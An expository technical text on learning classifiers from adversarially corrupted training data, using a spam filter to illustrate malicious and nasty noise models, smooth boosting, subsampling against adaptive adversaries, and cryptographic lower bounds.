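Kearns and Li's greedy learner takes advantage of the fact that a spam rule may depend on only a few of the listed words. It repeatedly adds the condition that rejects the least spam per legitimate email excluded. On corrupted data, the learner should not have to exclude every email marked legitimate, because a forgery that looks like ordinary spam could then make it add a condition that rejects much of the real spam. It therefore solves a partial cover problem, in which the chosen conditions must exclude at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the legitimate emails while keeping the total spam they reject as low as possible.

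The greedy rule needs an adjustment near the end. Suppose ten more emails need excluding. One condition excludes exactly ten and rejects 1% of the spam, while another excludes 100 and rejects 5%. The second rejects less spam per email excluded, but 90 of its exclusions are surplus. The algorithm therefore counts only the ten it still needs and picks the first. Kearns and Li prove that the spam rejection rates of the chosen conditions add up to at most (2H(m) + 3) times the minimum possible total, where m is the number of legitimate emails and H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is close to ln m.

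This bound determines the tolerable noise rate. If the target has k conditions, each rejects only forged spam, at most a fraction η of the spam source. The rejected fractions therefore sum to at most about kη for the target and at most order ηk log m for the greedy rule. The greedy rule's sum must stay below ε/2. The necessary m grows with the logarithm of the number of words n, so the learner's rate, ε/(k log((k log n)/ε)) up to a constant, barely depends on n. With five conditions and 10% error, going from 100 words to a million lowers this expression by about a sixth. The general rate for conjunctions, (ε/n) ln(n/ε), falls by a factor of more than 4,000 over the same range.

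With 100 words, the guaranteed rate for five conditions was only about 0.04%. Repeated runs can tolerate more noise if the underlying learner also makes use of the target being short. There are about 2.5 billion conjunctions with at most five conditions, so the counting formula gives s ≈ 1,800 and a noise rate of about 0.4%. However, the runs would use about 36 million emails, while the greedy learner's cover step needs about 6,500 legitimate ones, plus enough spam to estimate the costs. Kearns and Li suggest using whichever method tolerates more noise in a given case.

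Aslam's version for short conjunctions of k conditions tolerates noise of order ε/(k log(1/ε)), which no longer depends on the number of words. It first discards every condition that rejects more than a small share of the spam. It then repeatedly adds a surviving condition that excludes at least a fraction 1/(2k) of the remaining legitimate mail. For k = 5 and 10% error, it adds up to about 30 conditions, so each may reject at most 0.17% of the spam. An adversary who controls more than that share of the spam source can get one of the target's conditions discarded.

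For five conditions and 100 words, exhaustive search is a better choice than either greedy method. A computer can test all 2.5 billion rules against 10,000 emails in hours. This is exact ERM, and apart from sampling error it reaches the deterministic limit of 5.26% at 5% malicious noise. With 10,000 words there are more than 10^19 rules, too many to search exhaustively in practice.

### Boosting without feeding the forgeries

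A boosting algorithm combines rough rules into an accurate one. It repeatedly calls a weak learner, whose rules only have to beat guessing by a small amount called the advantage. After each call it gives more weight to the emails that the rules so far have misclassified, and at the end it takes a vote of all the rules. On corrupted data, this concentrates the training on forged emails. These contradict the target, so good rules keep disagreeing with their labels and their weight keeps growing.

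In an example from *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003), the weak learner can tolerate 10% noise and only 1% of the m training examples are corrupt. If the booster gives single examples a weight of 20/m, the corrupt ones can make up 20% of what the weak learner sees, and it may fail. Capping every weight at 10/m keeps the corrupt examples' share at or below 10%. Thomas Dietterich had already suggested that skewed weights explain why AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can perform badly on noisy data.

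Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, enforces such a cap:

1. Give every email a weight of 1 and a score of 0.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted emails.
3. Raise the score of each email that the new rule labels correctly and lower the others, then subtract a small fixed amount from every score.
4. Give emails with a score of zero or less a weight of 1, and the others a weight that shrinks exponentially as the score rises.
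5. If the average weight is below a chosen value κ, stop and output the vote of all the rules. Otherwise return to step 2.

While the algorithm runs, the total weight is at least κm and no email has a weight above 1, so no email gets more than 1/κ times an equal share of the weight. When it stops, less than a fraction κ of the emails can have weight 1, and these include every email that the vote gets wrong. Servedio sets κ = ε/4, so for 10% error the corrupt emails' share can grow at most 40-fold. AdaBoost has no such limit, but it needs fewer rounds because the number is proportional to log(1/κ) instead of 1/κ.

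Servedio proves that the cap cannot be much tighter. A booster with a substantially lower cap would let some learner tolerate a malicious noise rate above ε/(1 + ε), which Kearns and Li showed is impossible for deterministic rules.

### Halfspaces with a margin

To use SmoothBoost on halfspaces, Servedio scales every email to a vector of length at most 1 and assumes that each genuine email lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the target's boundary. The distribution is otherwise arbitrary, and forged emails can lie anywhere. If the company codes 100 words as +1 or −1 and divides each value by 10, a target that depends on one word has γ = 0.1. For a majority vote of three words, γ is about 0.06.

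The weak learner reverses the vectors of legitimate emails, averages all the vectors using the current weights, and takes the result as the filter's word weights. Every genuine email pushes this average at least γ in the target's direction, while a forged one can push it back by up to 1. The average still points roughly the right way if the forgeries have less than about a fraction γ of the total weight. Servedio's proof allows them γ/4. Since boosting can multiply their share by 4/ε, and chance may double their number, the final condition is

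η ≤ εγ/32.

For 10% error and a margin of 0.1, the tolerable noise rate is about 0.03%, or three emails in 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample size is 1/(εγ)², which is 10,000 here. The number of words doesn't affect the tolerable noise rate unless it changes the margin.

The Perceptron achieves the same rate up to constants. It processes emails one at a time and corrects its weights after each mistake, and a forged email can cause about 1/γ extra mistakes. Peter Auer and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi showed how to convert such a bound into a PAC guarantee. If each forgery causes at most B extra mistakes, the learner tolerates a noise rate of ε/(2B).

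Another version of Servedio's weak learner corresponds to Winnow, an algorithm suited to targets with few relevant words. This weak learner in effect picks the single word most correlated with the labels. For a conjunction with k conditions, Servedio's formula gives a tolerable noise rate of ε/(32(2k − 1)), regardless of the number of words. For five conditions and 10% error, this is about 0.035%, close to the greedy learner's figure. The output is a halfspace instead of a conjunction.

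### Getting past εγ

*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) raises the tolerable noise rate to order εγ√(log(1/γ)) for margins below 1/7. Its weak learner takes the majority vote of about log(1/γ) halfspaces drawn at random without looking at the data, so forged emails can't influence how a vote is built. Each vote has probability of order γ² of beating random guessing by order γ√(log(1/γ)), so the learner generates many votes and uses the data only to choose between them. The chosen vote's larger advantage over guessing takes more forged emails to cancel out.

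The improvement is mainly theoretical. For a margin of 0.1, the extra factor is less than 2, and the constants in the proof guarantee success only when fewer than two emails in a million are corrupt.

Long and Servedio also prove that methods such as logistic regression, which minimise a smooth convex penalty instead of the number of mistakes, can fail at a noise rate of 16εγ. Their counterexample includes a rare kind of genuine email whose vector has length about γ, as an email with very few listed words might. The adversary adds emails of length 1 in the same direction with the opposite label. An email's initial effect on the weights is proportional to its length, so each added email offsets about 1/γ of the rare genuine ones, and the method learns to misclassify the rare kind. At 5% noise and a target error of 10%, the result applies to every margin γ up to about 3%. Common forms of regularisation,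 which penalise large weights, do not prevent the failure.

A learner can also trade computing time for accuracy. Birnbaum and Shwartz (2012), in *Learning Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, compare the learner's error with the lowest error of any halfspace when points within a margin γ of its boundary count as mistakes. A polynomial-time learner can get within a factor of about 1/γ of that benchmark, while known methods for matching it take time exponential in about 1/γ. Birnbaum and Shwartz obtain results between these extremes, including some cases where a polynomial-time learner achieves a factor that grows more slowly than 1/γ, and extend them to malicious noise. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, still lists Long and Servedio's rate as the best for efficient algorithms that assume only a margin.

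### Choosing a method at 5% corruption

The last column below uses a target error of 10% and the constants from the proofs.

| Method | What it needs | Tolerable rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untouched sample | a noise-free learner | 1/s | 0.01% for conjunctions over 100 words |
| Repeated runs | a noise-free learner | (ln s)/s, at most ε/8 | 0.1% for the same class |
| Partial cover | a target with at most k conditions | order ε/(k log((k log n)/ε)) | 0.04% for k = 5 and n = 100 |
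| Smooth boosting | a margin γ | εγ/32 | 0.03% for γ = 0.1 |
| Boosted random halfspaces | a margin γ below 1/7 | order εγ√(log(1/γ)) | below 0.0002% for γ = 0.1 |

All of these figures are at least 50 times too low for a file with 5% corruption. Loose proofs explain only part of the gap, because even if the constant in Servedio's condition were 1, a margin of 0.1 and an error of 10% would allow only 1% noise.

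The methods are useful when corruption is rare, for instance because the company accepts reports only from long-standing accounts. Repeated runs suit a large webmail service with a steady supply of new reports, especially if its rules belong to an unusual class for which only a noise-free learner exists. Partial cover is worth trying when only a few words out of many thousands decide the label and the company wants a rule its staff can read.

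Smooth boosting is the most practical of the three for a single file of 10,000 emails with many features, if the margin is reasonably large. Shen points out that a margin of only 1/d gives no better rate than Kearns and Li's ε/d, and that margins matter mainly when they are at least of order 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 words. The company can't verify the margin directly from a corrupted file, because the target is unknown and forged emails may lie on the boundary.

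Blanc and colleagues show that repeated runs and smooth boosting also work under nasty noise, tolerating the same noise rates up to constants. An efficient halfspace learner needs further assumptions about the distribution to tolerate a noise rate that does not shrink with the target error or the margin. Shen, for example, assumes both a margin and tightly concentrated data.

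## Extending a guarantee from added points to removed points

Repeated runs and smooth boosting carry over to nasty noise because of a general theorem, which Blanc and colleagues prove for every efficient distribution-independent learner. Suppose an efficient learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the input distribution. They convert it into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate whose error, with probability 1 − 1.01δ, is at most

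1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η).

Any constant above 1 can replace 1.01. The conversion only selects the emails to train the original learner on and combines the resulting rules, so it doesn't depend on how the learner works internally.

At 5% noise, the best deterministic error under malicious noise is 5.26%, which the formula converts to 5% + 5% = 10%, ignoring the factor of 1.01. The best randomised error, 2.63%, becomes 2.5% + 5% = 7.5%. Both results match the known limits for nasty noise, so, as Blanc pointed out, no general conversion could do noticeably better. The extra error is small when noise is rare. A learner with 10% error at a noise rate of 0.1%, for example, ends up with 10.09%.

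The proof gives the adversary its two extra powers one at a time, first the power to remove emails and then the power to read the file.

### Removed mail only changes the input distribution

In Huber contamination, outliers come from a distribution fixed in advance. A malicious adversary can produce the same data by drawing from that distribution whenever it gets to choose an example, so a learner for malicious noise also handles Huber contamination.

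Total-variation noise lets the adversary remove points as well as add them, since the corrupted distribution can be any distribution within total variation distance η of the clean one. The proof describes this distance using a coupling, a way of drawing one item from each of two distributions so that each item follows its own distribution but the two may depend on each other. The distance is at most η exactly when some coupling makes the two items differ with probability at most η. If η is 5%, one can therefore picture the adversary changing a randomly drawn genuine email with overall probability at most 5%, by a rule it chose beforehand.

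We can set aside 5% of the probability, including every case in which the adversary makes a change. The other 95% consists of genuine, correctly labelled emails whose inputs follow some distribution D′. If we treat the 5% as outliers, the learner faces Huber contamination with D′ in place of D.

Suppose refund scams make up 3% of the company's mail. The adversary removes all of them, along with another 2% of the mail, and replaces them with forgeries. D′ is then the distribution of mail at a company that never receives refund scams. A distribution-independent learner has to succeed for that company too, so it returns a rule with error at most ε on D′.

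The real company's mail is 95% D′ and 5% removed mail. The learner may never have seen any of the removed mail, so the rule may be wrong about all of it. Its total error is therefore at most ε(1 − η) + η.

This argument uses the learner's guarantee only for D′, so it also works for some learners that make assumptions about the data. If every genuine email lies at least a distance γ from the target's boundary, so does every email that remains after the removal, and a margin-based guarantee still applies. A guarantee for one known distribution generally does not apply, because D′ is a different distribution.

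### An adversary who has read the file

In total-variation noise, the adversary chooses the corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. Blanc and Valiant call such an adversary oblivious, and they call an adversary adaptive if it sees the sample before corrupting it. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference as a change in the order of two conditions. Against an oblivious adversary, the learner must succeed on most samples from each permitted corrupted distribution, whereas against an adaptive one, for most clean samples, it must succeed however the adversary corrupts the sample.

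Some algorithms satisfy the first condition and fail the second completely. In an example adapted from Blanc, Lange and colleagues, a training program has a bug that ruins the spam filter whenever the number of emails marked spam is a multiple of 100. If half of all mail is spam, the count in 10,000 emails has a standard deviation of 50, so the bug ruins the filter about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary can change the share of spam, but the count still varies by chance and the failure rate stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary can count the emails marked spam, relabel at most 50 to reach the nearest multiple of 100, and ruin the filter every time.

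The remedy is to collect more data than the program needs and train on a random part of it. Suppose the company collects a million emails and trains on 10,000 of them. The adversary may now alter 50,000 emails, enough to set the total count of spam exactly. But it has to make its changes before the company draws the 10,000, and the spam count in that subsample still has a standard deviation of almost 50, so the failure rate returns to about 1%. This works only if the adversary can't predict the draw, so the company should choose its random seed after the file is final and keep it secret.

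Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that subsampling works for every learner and every standard kind of corruption. They proved this for adversaries who only add examples. They also showed that if any conversion works with m examples, subsampling works with about m². Blanc and Valiant proved the general case.

A single oblivious adversary cannot always produce nearly the same subsample as a given adaptive one, so the most obvious proof fails. Blanc and Valiant show this with a file of coin tosses, up to half of which the adaptive adversary may change. It checks whether heads or tails are in the majority and changes all the others to match. Any two tosses from the file now agree, and they are as likely to be two heads as two tails. A single oblivious adversary cannot produce this result, because its tosses are independent draws from one distribution. A mixture of two oblivious adversaries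 can, if a coin toss decides between one that always produces heads and one that always produces tails.

Their main lemma states that some mixture of oblivious adversaries always comes close enough, provided the full sample is large enough. If no single oblivious adversary can make the learner fail with probability above δ, then choosing among them at random cannot either.

To construct the mixture, the proof reveals k random emails from the corrupted file and treats each possible outcome as a separate case. Two conditions must hold in a typical case:

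- The n emails in the subsample must be nearly independent of one another. This follows from a strengthened form of the pinning lemma, a result known in statistical physics, by which fixing a few of many dependent variables makes small groups of the others almost independent. It requires k to be of order n² ln q/α².
- An oblivious adversary must be able to produce nearly the same distribution of emails. Revealing too much of the file would break this condition, because the emails would then all come from a short list that looks nothing like the company's mail. It requires the full sample to be of order n²k ln q/α².

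Here α is the extra probability of failure that the company will accept, and q is the number of different things the adversary can turn one email into. Substituting the first requirement into the second gives a full sample of

m = O(n⁴ (ln q)²/α⁴).

This covers an adversary who changes a fixed 5% of the file. In the original definition the number of changes is binomial, which raises the probability of failure by at most about n/√m, because the few changes beyond 5% rarely enter the subsample. This increase is negligible for samples this large.

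### What the subsample costs

For a learner that trains on 1,000 emails with 100 yes/no features, q is 2^101 and ln q is about 70. If the company accepts an extra failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 8 × 10^20 emails, up to a constant factor. If the adversary can change only labels, q is 2 and the figure falls to about 8 × 10^16. The formula is polynomial in the quantities that matter to the theory, but both figures are larger than the number of emails any company will ever have.

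A smaller increase in sample size might be enough, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some increase is unavoidable. Their example is the problem of estimating how many values a uniform distribution has. Suppose spammers use a million templates equally often and the company wants to estimate that number from 10,000 emails. A clean sample contains about 50 pairs of identical emails, and the company can estimate the number of templates from this count. An oblivious adversary who removes 5% of the distribution barely changes the frequency of repeats. An adaptive adversary can delete one email from each pair, using about 50 of its 500 deletions, which makes the number of templates appear far larger. In general, the sample size needed against an oblivious adversary is about the square root of that needed against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors.

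The gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries can arise even without deletions. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) study how to decide whether Gaussian data has mean zero. For suitable parameters, n examples are enough against an oblivious adversary, but about n^(4/3) are needed against an adaptive one, even if it can only add points. They also give strong evidence that the gap disappears for this problem when the algorithm must be efficient.

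On an unbounded domain, the gap can be infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds points but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. This is consistent with the formula for m, which grows with q. The result concerns estimating a distribution, and the paper calls the problem somewhat contrived. An efficient classifier reads only finitely many bits of each email, so q stays finite.

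Learners that use only statistical queries don't need the larger sample that subsampling requires, because they use only averages of the data, which both kinds of adversary can shift by about the same amount. Blanc, Lange and colleagues prove that such a learner, unmodified, behaves almost the same against both. They add that, as far as they knew, every statistical algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form. It therefore makes sense for a company to check whether its learner depends on the data only through averages before planning to collect 10^20 emails.

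### Why a held-out test can fail

The sample size above grows as 1/α⁴, so reducing the extra failure probability from 5% to one in a million would multiply it by about 6 × 10^18. Clean data allows a method that needs far fewer examples. The company trains the learner on several separate pieces of the file, tests all the rules on a held-out piece, and keeps the best. If each run succeeds half the time, the chance that 20 runs all fail is about one in a million.

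Under nasty noise, one adversary corrupts the training pieces and the held-out piece together, so a forged email in a training piece can carry information about the held-out piece. Blanc and colleagues use this to build a counterexample, described here in terms of the spam filter.

The class has only two rules, "everything is spam" and "everything is legitimate". Genuine mail is uniform over a million possible emails. The company splits its 10,000 emails into 20 training pieces of 450 and a test piece of 1,000. Its learner finds the majority label in a piece and, 90% of the time, returns the rule that gives every email this label. The other 10% of the time, it looks in the piece for a special email that contains a list of other emails. It then gives the majority label to the emails on the list and the opposite label to the rest. If it finds no list, it gives every email the opposite label.

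This odd learner has an expected error of at most about 10% whatever the adversary does, because it nearly always identifies the majority label correctly. On clean data, the bad rules would also fail the held-out test, because they would get every test email wrong.

The nasty adversary reads the file, writes one email that lists everything in it, and replaces about 500 others with correctly labelled copies of that email. A random piece of 450 emails almost certainly contains a copy. About two of the 20 rules are then bad, but they label every email in the file correctly, including the test emails. On fresh mail they are wrong at least 99% of the time, because the file contains at most 1% of the million possible emails. All 20 rules score perfectly on the test, so the company must choose among them at random and ends up with a useless filter about 10% of the time. Extra training pieces and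 a larger test set don't help.

### Averaging the rules instead of choosing one

Blanc and colleagues repair the method by dropping the test:

1. Shuffle the file at random and cut it into k groups of n emails.
2. Train the learner on each group.
3. Output a filter that picks one of the k rules at random for each new email.

The filter's error is the average of the k rules' errors. In the counterexample, the company now gets a filter with about 10% error nearly every time. With the held-out test, it got a perfect filter 90% of the time and a disastrous one otherwise.

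The groups are not independent, because the adversary saw the whole file before making any changes, so a standard concentration bound does not directly show that the average error rarely rises far above the learner's expected error. The random shuffle still guarantees that the clean versions of the k groups are independent samples of genuine mail. It also guarantees that the adversary's budgets, the numbers of corrupted emails in each group, are independent of one another and binomial with parameters n and η. The adversary can choose only the coupling between samples and budgets, for instance by making more changes in groups whose clean emails happen to be least informative.

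Let f(S, z) be the largest expected error that an adversary can cause by changing at most z emails in a clean group S. Let ε now stand for the learner's expected error under nasty noise. By definition, the average of f over any coupling of a single group with a single budget is at most ε. The proof shows that a successful attack on all k groups would yield a coupling whose average exceeds ε, which is impossible.

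Suppose an attack makes the average of f over the k groups exceed

ε + √(2 ln(1/δ)/k)

with probability at least δ. Consider only the occasions when this happens, and pick one of the k groups at random. One might expect its clean emails to be very unusual, since the event is rare. But an event of probability δ can shift the distribution of a randomly chosen item among k independent draws by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) in total variation distance. With 1,000 fair coin tosses, for example, even an event as rare as one in a million can raise the expected share of heads only from 50% to about 58%. A rare event can make one toss certain, but it cannot bias all 1,000 by much.

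The same bound applies to the group's budget. The proof can therefore replace the chosen group with an ordinary clean sample and its budget with an ordinary binomial one, and each replacement changes the item with probability at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)). Since f lies between 0 and 1, the two replacements together lower its average by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/k), which leaves the average above ε. An adversary facing a single group could then use this coupling to push the learner's expected error above ε, which contradicts the definition of ε.

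Once the learner's own randomness is accounted for, the constants in the proof give about 9,500 groups for an average within 5 percentage points of ε with 99% confidence. For a failure probability of one in a million, the number rises only to about 26,000. In the full conversion from malicious noise, each group is a sample of size m, because the learner being amplified is the one that subsamples.

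### What the company gains

For repeated runs, the converted learner avoids two problems with the original method and tolerates the same noise rate up to constants. The original method relies on a few batches being clean by chance, but a nasty adversary who knew in advance how the learner would split the file could put corrupted emails in every batch. The original method also ends with a held-out test, which raises the problem described above.

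Boosting turns a weak learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η into an accurate learner that tolerates nasty noise at a rate of order ηε. The added error is tiny at such rates. At 0.03% noise, for example, an error of 10% rises only to 10.03% under the formula, before it is multiplied by 1.01.

These results don't help with a file of 10,000 emails with 5% corruption, because the tolerable noise rates are as low as before and the proven sample sizes are enormous. A direct analysis of a particular learner, where one exists, is much more useful. ERM and Blanc's malicious-noise learner, for example, both withstand nasty noise without conversion and with ordinary sample sizes. The equivalence is more helpful to someone designing a new efficient learner, who can prove a guarantee in the simpler malicious model and know that nasty noise will not defeat the approach altogether.

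If a vendor offers the company a distribution-independent guarantee for malicious noise, the company need not reject the product just because an intruder can delete emails. It should add η to the promised error and ask how much data the nasty-noise version needs.

Blanc and Valiant also suggest that practitioners try subsampling even when they cannot tell which noise model fits their data. With a fixed dataset, a filter trained on 1,000 of the 10,000 emails has more ordinary sampling error than one trained on all of them. Averaging filters trained on ten random groups uses all the data, but each filter still learns from only 1,000 emails.

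### Deterministic filters

Subsampling alone preserves the form of the output, so a learner that returns deterministic rules still does so. The error bound is ε(1 − η) + η, without the factor 1.01, but the sample size grows polynomially in the inverse of the failure probability. Averaging makes this growth logarithmic, but it also makes the filter randomised. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a deterministic filter can achieve both the low error and the logarithmic growth.

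A majority vote of the k rules would be deterministic, but it can be wrong about any email that half of the rules misclassify, so its error can be twice their average error. Hashing works better when no single email is common, because it makes a randomised filter deterministic with little loss of accuracy. The open question therefore matters mainly for data with heavy points, such as the templates of a large spam campaign.

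## When the distribution is known, removal can be much harder to resist

The conversion from malicious to nasty noise requires a learner that succeeds on every input distribution. Many efficient learners succeed on only one, such as the uniform distribution, and for these Blanc and colleagues prove that no general conversion exists. Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. Under that assumption, for any constant r, however large, there are a concept class and a noise rate η for which the following hold on uniformly distributed inputs:

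- An efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η.
- No efficient algorithm learns it to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

The gap concerns computing time only. With unlimited time, ERM would still keep the error to about twice the nasty noise rate.

### Where the earlier argument breaks

The earlier proof works only if the learner succeeds on D′, the distribution of the genuine mail that remains after the removal. A learner designed for uniform inputs may fail on D′, because D′ is no longer uniform.

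Knowing the distribution helps a learner notice that emails are missing. But a nasty adversary can leave every text in place and change only labels, so the inputs still look exactly as they should. Blanc and colleagues construct a class in which relabelling a few well-chosen emails destroys the information that an efficient learner needs.

### Labels that only a key can predict

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Websites that store scrambled passwords rely on functions believed to have this property. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could invert any easily computed function.

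In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The theorem needs only one secure one-way function, so it would still hold even if many candidate functions were broken.

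Cryptographers can build a family of pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. Each secret key selects one function, which gives every input a label. Anyone with the key can compute these labels quickly, but no efficient algorithm without it can distinguish them from coin tosses, even if it can query the labels of inputs of its choice. An efficient learner without the key therefore cannot predict new labels noticeably better than chance, however many examples it receives.

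No efficient algorithm could learn a class that contained only pseudorandom functions, even from clean data. Blanc and colleagues make their class learnable by encoding each function's key in the labels of other inputs, in a form that survives malicious noise but not nasty noise.

### A codeword with two ones

Suppose half of all possible emails belong to a "key side" of 20 equal blocks, and the other half to a "value side". Emails are uniformly distributed, so a clean file of 10,000 has about 250 in each block and 5,000 on the value side.

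The target gives all the emails in a block the same label. With spam as 1 and legitimate as 0, the labels of the 20 blocks form a 20-bit codeword, which in this example always has exactly two ones. On the value side, the target follows a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword. A learner with clean data can read the codeword, work out the key and label everything correctly.

A nasty adversary with a noise rate of 5% relabels all the emails in the two spam blocks as legitimate. The number of these emails, about 500, follows exactly the binomial distribution that the definition of nasty noise allows. Every block is now labeled 0, as it would be after the same attack on any other codeword. The learner therefore can't use the key side to learn anything about the target or to tell which labels were changed.

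All of the roughly 5,000 labels on the value side are still correct. With unlimited time, a learner could try every key until one fit the labels. An efficient learner can only guess, so it mislabels about half of the value side and has an overall error of at least about 25%.

A malicious adversary with the same noise rate cannot empty a block. About 238 genuine emails remain in each, and chance alone will rarely push that number below 190. The learner can use this as a threshold:

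1. Count the spam and legitimate labels in each block.
2. If only one label occurs at least 190 times, take it as the block's bit.
3. Otherwise, mark the block "?".

The true label reaches the threshold in every block, so the learner never reads a wrong bit. To hide a bit, the adversary has to add at least 190 emails with the opposite label. Its 500 or so forgeries are enough to do this in two blocks but not in three.

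| Training file | What the 20 blocks spell |
|---|---|
| Clean | 00000100000000010000 |
| 5% nasty noise | 00000000000000000000 |
| 5% malicious noise | 00000?000000000?0000 |

The learner can tell from the contradictory labels where the adversary acted. In the last row, both question marks must be ones, because every codeword has two ones. If the adversary had hidden a one and a zero instead, two candidate codewords would remain. The learner could then compute the key for each and test it on the value side. The right key fits every genuine email there, while a wrong one typically fits about half.

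This learner depends on the uniform distribution because it has to know how many genuine emails each block should contain. If genuine emails never fell in block 6, the adversary could fill it with forgeries and choose the bit the learner reads there. On a distribution with only value-side emails, no efficient learner could succeed even without noise. The class therefore doesn't contradict the theorem about distribution-independent learners.

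The gap comes entirely from the power to choose which emails to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues prove that their learner also withstands strong malicious noise, in which the adversary sees the whole sample. The nasty attack relabels two blocks, which the adversary can decide to do in advance, without seeing any of the sample. Because the attack involves no forged text, an adversary limited to agnostic noise could carry it out too.

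### Codewords long enough to hide a key

Only 190 strings of 20 bits have exactly two ones, so a learner could try them all. Codewords that hide a key must be long, and there must be exponentially many of them. But if every string with few ones were a codeword, malicious noise would leave too many candidates. Suppose the codeword has 2,000 bits, 200 of them ones, and the adversary hides 100 of the ones and 100 of the zeros. About 10^59 strings with 200 ones would then match the bits the learner can still read.

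Blanc and colleagues therefore use an error-correcting code, a set of codewords chosen so that a damaged one can still be identified. Their code is efficiently list-decodable from erasures, which means that if the adversary erases no more than a certain fraction of the bits, an efficient algorithm can list every codeword that matches the remaining bits, and the list is always short.

To obtain such a code, they start with a random linear code, in which the bitwise sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. They then discard every codeword in which the fraction of ones exceeds some small value a. The original code has to be large enough for many light codewords to remain, but a larger code tolerates fewer erasures. Exponentially many light codewords remain as long as the tolerated fraction of erasures is below the binary entropy

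H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

For a = 10%, H(a) is about 47%. A nasty adversary can therefore blank the codeword by changing 10% of the blocks, while a malicious one would have to erase about 47% of them to defeat the decoder. If half of the mail is on the key side, this corresponds to a noise rate of 5% for the nasty adversary and about 19% for the malicious one.

The ratio H(a)/a is roughly log₂(1/a) + 1.44 for small a, so it grows without limit as the ones become rarer. It grows slowly, so a very large gap is possible only at very low noise rates. A tenfold gap requires a to be about 0.25%, which gives noise rates of about 0.12% and 1.2%. To guarantee a ratio of r, the proof uses a = 2^(−8r), which is smaller than necessary. For r = 10, this is below 10^(−24).

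The learner has to accept a list of candidates because light codewords are close together. Two codewords with at most 10% ones differ in at most 20% of their bits, and an adversary can make them indistinguishable by erasing those bits. If the learner needed a unique answer from the key side, the gap could not be much larger than two. The learner can use the value side to choose from the list.

### Turning a codeword into a random key

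The security of a pseudorandom function depends on a key that is random or very nearly so, so a codeword that is 90% zeros would make a poor key. Decoding it into a shorter message doesn't help, because only the few messages whose codewords are mostly zeros can occur.

Blanc and colleagues solve this with a seeded extractor, a function that uses a short random seed to turn an uneven source of randomness into nearly uniform bits. If no string from the source has probability above 2^(−k), their extractor produces at least k/2 such bits. Each target in the class consists of a codeword and a seed, and the extractor turns the pair into the key.

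The labels on the key side don't reveal the seed, so the learner has to try every possible seed. This is feasible because the seed's length is only logarithmic in the number of features. A 20-bit seed, for example, has about a million possible values. The learner computes a key for every combination of a seed and a codeword on its list, then outputs the resulting rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The target is among these rules, so apart from sampling error the output has error at most η/(1 − η), by the same argument as for ERM. The proof gives a looser bound of about 4η.

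The constants in the detailed proof are not quite enough to prove the theorem's 51% limit. They put about half of the inputs on the key side, where a learner can do well by labelling everything legitimate, so the argument excludes only accuracies above about 75%. An easy fix is to shrink the key side to 2% of the inputs, which lowers the limit to 51%. The noise rates in the example then fall from 5% and 19% to about 0.2% and 0.9%, but the ratio between them hardly changes.

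### Learners that ignore contradictions

The learner for malicious noise succeeds because it treats contradictory labels as evidence. Many learners do not. Blanc and colleagues define an ICE learner, short for "ignore contradictory examples", as one that works in two stages:

1. Find two copies of the same email with opposite labels and delete both. Repeat until no such pair is left.
2. Train on the remaining emails.

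Adding a contradictory pair to the file therefore never changes the output. Apart from how it breaks ties, ERM has this property without an explicit deletion step, because every deterministic rule misclassifies exactly one email in a contradictory pair.

Correlational statistical query algorithms also qualify. These are statistical query learners whose queries may only ask for the average of g(x)y, where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and g is a function of the learner's choice with values between −1 and 1. If g(x) is 1 when "refund" occurs and 0 otherwise, the answer measures how strongly the word points to spam. A contradictory pair contributes g(x) − g(x) = 0 to the total. (The learner should divide the total by a fixed number, since the pair does change the size of the file.)

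When the distribution is known, any statistical query can be answered this way. For example, the fraction of emails that are spam and lack "refund" is half the sum of two numbers. One is the fraction of all emails that lack "refund", which the learner can compute from the distribution. The other is the average of g(x)y, where g(x) is 1 for emails that lack the word and 0 for the rest.

For ICE learners, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of about two. Suppose an efficient ICE learner reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η on some fixed distribution. Blanc and colleagues convert it into an efficient learner that handles nasty noise on the same distribution at rate κη, for any constant κ below 1/2. The error and the failure probability grow by about 1%.

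The proof shows that a malicious adversary can make an ICE learner train on exactly the file that a nasty adversary would have produced. Take a malicious noise rate of 10% and a file of 10,000 emails, of which 1,000 are open to corruption. The other 9,000 are a fair sample of genuine mail. Suppose a nasty adversary with a rate of 4.5% would have replaced 405 of these 9,000. The malicious adversary can spend its 1,000 forgeries as follows:

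1. It copies each of the 405 emails that the nasty adversary would have removed and gives each copy the opposite label.
2. It adds the 405 emails that the nasty adversary would have inserted.
3. It uses the remaining 190 to make 95 contradictory pairs.

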